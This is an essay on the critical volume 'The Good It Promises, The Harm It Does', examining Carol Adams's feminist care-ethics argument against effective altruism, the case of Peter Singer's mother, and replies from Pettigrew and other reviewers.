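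Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo had already answered this objection in 2018, in a reference work that Gruen edited. They argued that effective altruists can and should evaluate whole social movements, using history and political theory where quantitative evidence is lacking. Crary accepts part of this answer, so she looks for a more fundamental flaw.

She finds it in the idea that people should make moral judgements from "the point of view of the universe", a phrase Singer took from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. She cites against it a group of women who studied and taught philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They thought values could be real yet visible only to someone with the right sensitivity. Foot held that concern for others' well-being is one part of morality and cannot serve as an outside standard for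 judging the rest. For example, if an employer owes a worker $1,000 in wages, justice requires the employer to pay the worker even if a charity could do more good with the money. Crary would add that paying the worker does not produce a morally worse result, because there is no "most good" apart from what justice and kindness require.

Finally, she applies this to politics, arguing that nobody can understand racism or sexism without appreciating what its victims suffer, so a detached evaluator cannot properly judge the movements that oppose it. If she is right, better measurements will not remove the bias.

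The unpaid wages show that well-being is not all that matters, but not that a donor with no debts is confused to ask which of two charities will help more animals. Crary relies on such comparisons herself when she concludes that only efforts informed by the economics of factory farming could be "more than accidentally effective". She also concedes that welfare reforms can reduce animals' pain and might hasten the end of industrial farming, though she thinks they might instead help it survive. Her philosophical argument cannot settle which of these happens, because that is a factual question.

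### The contributors and their charge

The book has seventeen chapters, a foreword and a coda. Lucchese (2023), in *Book Post*, shared the full contents on a forum for effective altruists. Most of the titles concern animals, although the subtitle refers to effective altruism in general. Crary brought the philosophical case and a close knowledge of Oxford, where effective altruism began. Gruen brought her work on empathy and wrote the last chapter, "The Change We Need". Adams wrote the chapter on feminist care ethics. She also had the longest record of activism of the three editors, and she approached results differently from effective altruists. "We cannot measure the success of what we do based on the outcome," she told Population Balance, speaking of the long fight for abortion rights.

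The foreword is by Amia Srinivasan, a professor of social and political theory at Oxford who had criticised EA in the *London Review of Books* in 2015. She argues that critics should judge a political movement by its stated principles and also by its effects, including whom it gives power to and whom it silences. She believes that many effective altruists sincerely want a better world, and warns that ignoring the book's contributors would betray that commitment.

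Several of those contributors run or founded farm sanctuaries. Others are academics, among them the theologian David Clough and Michael Wise, who writes on the history of American wildlife conservation. Not all of the contributors want EA to disappear. Matthew Halteman invites effective altruists to support Black vegans, universities and religious communities as long shots that might succeed, and he thanked several members of the EA community for comments on his draft. Another chapter, by five authors, argues that advocates should reduce the suffering of chickens and sea animals now while working to end factory farming.

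In their introduction, the editors make the harsher charge that EA's preferred measurements push activists to work within the market institutions that cause much of the suffering, and that EA functions as an ideology that hides the injustice of those institutions. In its abstract for *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), the publisher similarly accuses effective altruists of supporting "some of the very social structures that cause suffering". Gruen gave examples in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism*, posted on the publisher's blog in December 2022: funders who pass over vegan food projects in poor neighbourhoods, funders who consider sanctuaries a bad use of money, and "effective" organisations that expand abroad and push local groups aside.

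Brenda Sanders's chapter is about the first of these. Through the Afro-Vegan Society and the Vegan SoulFest festival, she has reached tens of thousands of people with workshops, film screenings and food. After a prominent donor declined to fund her, she concluded that judging her work by its "return on investment" reflected a white view of activism. She calls the refusal to support Black activists in Black communities racist. She argues that people in those communities will listen to someone they trust who understands their culture, and that the mainstream animal movement largely ignores them.

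Sanders follows people through her classes and events as evidence of her influence, and believes this gives her a clearer picture than a leafleter could have. Attendance shows that she reaches people whom other groups miss, but to learn how much less meat they eat, she would have to compare them with similar people who never came. A donor could reasonably ask for that comparison and also pay for it, since a community group is unlikely to have money for research.

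Simone de Lima makes a related argument about Brazil, and in her title she calls EA's influence there an unsuspecting form of colonialism. She writes that international animal organisations set goals for their Brazilian branches from distant headquarters, with little knowledge of local history and politics. Her main example is their campaign for cage-free eggs, which is much the same around the world. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, she contrasts these organisations with the small community networks that kept people fed and supported. ACE's 2019 ratings complicate her case, because one of the two groups that Crary credited with seeking deeper change was Brazil's own vegetarian society. The ratings don't address de Lima's complaint about who sets the goals in the international groups, but she would need to show how much of that is due to EA funding rather than the ordinary habits of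 large charities.

In a 2024 episode of the podcast Think Like Vegan, Crary and Gruen returned to the question behind both chapters. The episode, *What's Effective Altruism and what are some alternatives?*, is about who decides whether an act is effective, and for whom.

### The coda on longtermism

Adams, Crary and Gruen co-wrote the coda, "Future-Oriented Effective Altruism: What's Wrong with Longtermism?" Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Its supporters often argue from the expected number of future lives. If ten trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million would be worth ten million lives on average, more than almost any charity could save today.

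The editors particularly object to the place of animals in this reasoning, as Crary noted when she cited the coda in a later essay. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, counts Adams and her co-editors among the writers who think longtermism is clearly false and would still be false if there were more future people. Their disagreement is therefore with the method rather than the population estimates.

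The later essay, Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), discusses artificial intelligence. Longtermists such as the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill rank AI that does not share human values, along with engineered diseases, above climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. Crary finds this ranking callous because climate change is already killing and displacing people, many of them from groups that have long suffered injustice. She suspects that AI ranks higher partly because longtermists can imagine tackling it without changing the economic system. Ord's stated reason is that environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly and more likely to lead to it through political instability. Crary replies that an indirect route does not obviously make the environment less urgent, but she mainly objects to putting extinction ahead of present suffering.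 Crary made this argument about AI in her own name, and Adams's part in the coda is not enough to attribute it to Adams.

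## Adams's argument against effective altruism and the replies

Adams made her own case against EA in the book's ninth chapter, "A Feminist Ethics of Care Critique of Effective Altruism". Four of its readers have described parts of the argument in print. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew quotes it in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. Daniel Weltman summarises it for teachers in a review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Dan Boscov-Ellen mentions it in Oxford Public Philosophy's *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, and Liu (2025), in *Beyond efficiency*, cites it in support of care ethics. Their accounts fit together as follows:

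1. Activists, donors and theorists all speak from particular positions, which affect what they decide. Liu credits Adams with this point.
2. Effective altruists take as their model a reasoner who has no position. Pettigrew reports that Adams describes Singer as taking "the view from nowhere", and Weltman that she portrays the "rational economic man" at the heart of EA.
3. Some responsibilities come from a relationship, as a son's responsibility to his mother does. Pettigrew quotes Adams's example, which concerns Singer.
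4. A reasoner who sets aside his own relationships cannot recognise such a responsibility as a reason to act. This step follows Pettigrew's account of how Adams reads Singer's case.
5. Effective altruists therefore cannot explain why some plainly right acts are right, and care ethics can.

Rational economic man is the textbook figure who has no ties to anyone and always chooses whatever gets him the most of what he wants. Effective altruists want to benefit other people, so they resemble him in how they calculate but not in their motive. Boscov-Ellen adds that Adams finds patriarchal assumptions behind EA's methods. Adams may be right about where the ideal of detachment came from, but the men who valued it could still have been right about the value of malaria nets.

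Weltman also mentions specific harms done by sexual harassers in the EA community. These are evidence of how people in the movement behaved, and would be damning in any movement, but they do not show that impartial reasoning caused the behavior. The philosophical argument therefore depends mostly on the example of Singer and his mother.

### Singer's mother

In *The Dangerous Philosopher*, a 1999 *New Yorker* profile, Michael Specter reported that Singer's mother, Cora, had Alzheimer's disease and no longer recognised his children. Singer and his sister had hired a team of aides to look after her. Specter asked how a man who had written that we should do right without regard to proximity or family could spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on private care for his mother. Singer answered that it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money", and added that it gave work to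 people who found something worthwhile in it.

Neither Specter nor Singer was talking about EA, which began in the mid-2000s. Pettigrew is wrong to write that the interviewer asked Singer to reconcile his mother's care with his support for EA. Specter had in mind Singer's older view, set out in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. Effective altruists later adopted much of that view, so the example is still relevant to them. But it shows one utilitarian having difficulty with his own principles some years before the movement existed.

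According to Pettigrew, Adams thinks Singer was obviously required to pay for his mother's care. She faults him for failing to see that he had acted because he cared about her, and for disowning the decision afterwards. She suggests he could have said that he cared about his mother and had "a responsibility to help her as she suffers this disabling illness".

The interview partly supports her. Pressed to defend the spending, Singer pointed to the aides' jobs. That is a strange reason for a son to give, and it suggests that he could find no better one in his theory. In Times Higher Education's *My family and other animals*, he did give a reason that concerned Cora herself. He said it was reasonable to support the life of someone with Alzheimer's as long as they were not suffering, and that she was not. But that is a reason for anyone to keep her alive, and it doesn't explain why her son should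 pay. He again conceded that the money could do more good elsewhere.

It is less clear that Singer disowned anything. He was still paying for his mother's care when he spoke to Specter, and he added that such cases were perhaps harder than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother". That is close to the sentence Adams wanted from him, although he offered it as a puzzle, not a justification. A utilitarian could also say that a person who does less than the best is not always to blame. Singer's admission would then be accurate but not shameful. Adams would find this unsatisfying, because it still treats the care as a forgivable lapse, while she thinks it was his duty.

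Liu reports that by 2015, in *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer accepted that parents have special responsibilities to their children, partly because children need a parent's preferential love to develop well. That reason does not easily apply to a mother with dementia, because her development is not at stake. If she has a special claim on her son, it probably rests on what she has been to him, as Adams says.

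### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew has never belonged to the EA community, but he gives part of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities that help people, and he has written against longtermism. He argues that Singer had good reason to hesitate, not that Singer acted wrongly, and he grants that paying for the care was perhaps permissible. He writes from experience, having watched his grandmother suffer in a nursing home for the last ten years of her life.

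The argument depends on comparing the cost of care with the cost of saving children's lives. Care in Britain costs £800 a week on average, or about £200,000 over five years. Effective altruists estimate that the same money would prevent the deaths of fifty children, or one for every £4,000. The care figures are British and not what Singer paid in Melbourne, and the estimate for children could be quite wrong, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. If saving a child cost five times as much, the money would still save ten.

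Pettigrew first uses these figures to deny the editors' claim, in their introduction, that EA depends on impartiality. Someone may count the good of family and friends far more heavily than the good of strangers and still conclude that they should give money away, because the benefit to strangers can be large enough to outweigh that preference. If five years of better care did a tenth as much good as saving one child, Singer would have to count his mother's good more than five hundred times as heavily as a stranger's for the care to be the better choice.

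This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that partiality excuses the rich from giving. It only partly answers the editors, because it defends a version of effective altruism that people could hold, and the editors were attacking the version they had encountered. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary had set aside whether an effective altruist must judge acts by their consequences, and criticized the consequentialist outlook that had shaped the movement's institutions.

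The answer does not quite address Adams's position either. On her account, a son's responsibility to his mother is a separate kind of reason, as a promise is, rather than extra weight given to her comfort. It would still hold if his care brought her little comfort. Pettigrew anticipates this objection. He allows that the official version of care ethics may not tolerate trade-offs, but points out that most people do, at least when the numbers are large enough. Many would think it permissible to kill one person if that were certain to save a billion. Once Adams admits any such limit, she has to explain why fifty children fall short of it, and the sentence she offers Singer does not explain this. Other cases in the book add to the difficulty. Krista Hiddema approves of spending the $600,000 needed to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a pig who had become a companion animal, and it is hard to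 justify an upper limit on such care using a theory that sets none on care for a mother.

Pettigrew also rejects the picture of effective altruists as cold. He says the ones he has met feel visceral distress at anyone's suffering, and he thinks they take "the view from everywhere" rather than the view from nowhere. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls this levelling up, which means raising concern for strangers towards what one already feels for friends, without caring less about friends. Pettigrew then measures effective altruists against three tenets of care ethics, taken from the philosopher Stephanie Collins. Care ethicists ask people to deliberate with sympathy and attention to concrete particulars, to have caring attitudes, and to act to fulfil others' interests. He thinks effective altruists often do all three, since they collect evidence about how their help affects individual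 lives.

That answers the complaint about coldness, if his acquaintances are typical. But it stretches the idea of attention to particulars. A trial of malaria nets can show that fewer children died in the villages that received them, but nobody learns which children would have died without them. The donor cannot have a relationship with those fifty children. Adams and Donovan built care ethics on attention to a particular calf or person, and it is hard to see how anyone can attend to a child whom no one can identify.

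Yet Adams cannot easily leave strangers out, since her grief for one pony led her to stop eating cows she had never met. Pettigrew argues that once sympathy reaches everyone who suffers, a person with limited money has to choose among them. But refusing to eat a cow takes nothing from the pony, whereas money given to a distant child can't be spent on one's mother. Adams could therefore hold that people must avoid harming strangers and must also care for those close to them, and that a duty to rescue strangers comes after both. Many philosophers believe something like this. She would then need to defend the ranking, which Singer rejected in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality".

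The objection most likely to trouble Adams is about inequality. Pettigrew takes up the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians can never commit themselves to anything except utilitarianism. A utilitarian son cannot promise to care for his mother whatever happens, because he may have to choose between caring for her and saving many children. Pettigrew thinks a family could live with that if such choices were rare, but the globally wealthy face them often, because lifesaving treatment costs so little by their standards. He says this may be bad for utilitarianism, but it is no better for care ethics, because rich people mostly know other rich people, and when they look after those close to them, their money stays among the rich.

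Here Pettigrew argues from a value that Adams shares, as her years in Dunkirk show. A care theorist would probably answer that care has to be political, and that a decent state would provide for both the old and the poor so that no son had to choose between them. This is an attractive long-term aim, but it doesn't help Singer decide what to do with this year's money.

Pettigrew agrees with much of what the book says about listening to the people affected. A utilitarian who equates well-being with pleasure has no need to ask people what they want, and he thinks effective altruists can be paternalistic in this way. They spend heavily on estimating years of healthy life gained and much less on asking people what they want. He notes one exception, GiveDirectly, a charity long favoured by GiveWell that gives cash without conditions to very poor families in Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda. He also accepts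 that local people often know what will work. For example, campaigns for imitation meat are unlikely to change diets in rural Brazil or in poor American neighbourhoods, where people cannot afford it and the shops that sell it are far away. But he does not accept that local knowledge makes other evidence unnecessary, because causes and effects in a society can be hard to make out even for the people who live in it.

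Pettigrew also concedes a point about imagination. Effective altruists must list the possible actions and futures before they can calculate which action has the best expected result, and he suspects that their lists come from a few outspoken people and from science fiction. Activists who want a very different society have thought harder about the alternatives, and some have built small versions whose results others can study. This agrees with Adams's point that everyone speaks from a position, but Pettigrew treats a position as a source of information that a good calculator should collect, while Adams thinks it can also create a responsibility that nobody else has.

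He says little about the rest of her chapter. He only lists inattention to sexual harassment among the book's many complaints, and he does not discuss rational economic man or the charge of patriarchal bias.

### Other reviews

Weltman places Adams's chapter among the six that go beyond animal ethics and have more philosophical substance than most of the others, though he finds it complicated or hurried in places and recommends it for advanced students. He is harder on the book as a whole. He says many contributors barely engage with effective altruists' arguments, and some treat describing a position as enough to refute it. He names several papers by philosophers, including Theron Pummer and Brian Berkey, that anticipate objections in the book but that no contributor mentions. He also notes that the contributors do not discuss EA's work for people alive today. This omission is especially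 awkward for Adams, because Singer's alternative was to spend his money on helping people in poverty.

Chappell, who also reviewed the book, objected that it never weighs the harms it attributes to EA against the gains to others. This is a fair criticism of much of the volume. Losing funding does hurt a sanctuary, but nobody can tell whether the loss did harm overall without knowing what the money achieved elsewhere. The criticism is less fair to Adams's argument about Singer. She denies that he had to compare his mother with anyone, so faulting her for leaving out the comparison assumes that one was needed.

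Some readers inside the movement were more receptive. In the forum discussion that Lucchese started, Emre Kaplan, who works for an animal organisation with EA funding, called measurability bias the strongest criticism in the book. He quoted William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, on the activist Henry Spira, who stopped experiments on cats at a New York museum. The campaign helped perhaps a dozen cats, but Singer described it as the animal movement's first real victory and said it gave the movement momentum. MacAskill worried that effective altruists would not accept this as a reason to fund the campaign. But Kaplan thought the authors moved too quickly from the limits of measurement to supporting their favourite projects. Another commenter replied that advocates had tried symbolic campaigns for years with little clear benefit to farmed animals.

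Boscov-Ellen, a philosopher at the Pratt Institute, gives the warmest review. He calls the book's combined argument devastating and thinks its variety is its strength, because the activists' detailed accounts make EA's moral arithmetic look odd by contrast. He accepts the editors' view that EA is an ideology that serves the rich. He doubts that effective altruists will change their minds, and thinks the book is for people who might otherwise join them. This would explain why the contributors spend so little time on the other side's best arguments, but undecided readers need to see those arguments answered. Boscov-Ellen also says that the value of the activists' work is "immediately obvious to the reader", but donors ask for evidence because it is not obvious to them.

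Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers, attacks the book from the opposite direction. He is an abolitionist, meaning he wants to end all human use of animals and opposes reforms that make the use gentler. In Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, he complains that the book's contributors mostly argue about who gets the money and hardly ask what it should promote. He says only one essay recognises the importance of the debate between reform and abolition. He also says a feminist ethic of care promotes injustice unless it condemns all animal use and treats veganism as a moral minimum.

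This fits some contributors better than Adams, who has argued for a vegan life since the 1980s, though she still differs from Francione. He treats veganism as a rule that binds everyone now, while she is patient with her "blocked vegans". Another of his points does count against her chapter. He agrees that sexism in the animal movement is shocking, but says it long predates EA and that he was speaking out against sexist campaigns by People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals in 1989 and 1990. Adams's own correspondence about harassment goes back equally far, so the harassment is hard to blame on effective altruists' way of reasoning.

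Francione also doubts that good advocacy needs much money. He argues that if each of the world's estimated 90 million vegans persuaded one person a year, and the converts did the same, everyone would be vegan in about seven years, though he admits that this is unlikely. His argument is a claim about effectiveness, like those he criticises, and depends on converts staying vegan.

In a third review, for Oxford Public Philosophy, Wyatt Radzin, then an Oxford undergraduate, distinguished two kinds of objection that several of the book's contributors blur. The first is that EA fails by its own standards, for example when a burger chain adds a meatless option and a family with one vegetarian child keeps eating there. An effective altruist can accept that and change the plan. The second is that EA has the wrong standards. Radzin puts Adams's chapter in this group because its care ethics treats particular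 animals as deserving emotional bonds of their own, so better data would not answer her objection.

### Attempts at common ground

Two newer papers examine whether the standards conflict. In one of them, *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), Antonin Broi compares the two approaches to see whether care ethics yields a compelling critique of EA at the level of ethics. Broi concludes that they are largely compatible, and may even complement each other or converge. This seems right for most of what effective altruists recommend. A person can look after her mother and give a tenth of her income to prevent malaria, and neither Adams nor Singer would object. The approaches conflict when the money can only go to one of these, which is why Adams's example is useful.

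Liu sides with care ethics more often, but wants to keep EA's demand for evidence. Liu proposes a five-part framework: measured health gains, safeguards for dignity and rights, people's own reports of well-being and hope, effects on relationships and communities, and the potential for structural change. Liu applies it to the aftermath of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Aid agencies counted meals, litres of water and patients treated, while violence against women rose in the badly lit camps. Women's groups that organised night patrols struggled to find funding. Separate latrines with locks, which made the nights safer, would have cost only $30 to $60 more each than standard ones.

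The agencies used methods that Liu calls similar to EA's, so their failure is not EA's own. An effective altruist could also argue for the locks, since sixty dollars is very little to pay for preventing assaults. The mistake was to leave assaults out of the count. The Haiti case therefore shows why evaluators should measure more kinds of harm, but it does not show that some responsibilities cannot be measured. Liu recognises the harder problem of reconciling EA's impartiality with the special duties that care ethics defends, and suggests "tiered responsibility", in which duties to family sit within a wider concern for everyone. The paper does not say how far duties to family may limit that wider concern, so it would not help Singer decide whether to pay the aides. Liu also warns that effective altruists might adopt care as a sentimental extra and drop its feminist politics.

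Adams does not appear to have answered her reviewers in print. Of the three editors, Crary has come closest to a direct exchange with effective altruism's defenders. She debated Singer on the programme Open to Debate, where she argued against his view that effective altruism gets giving right.
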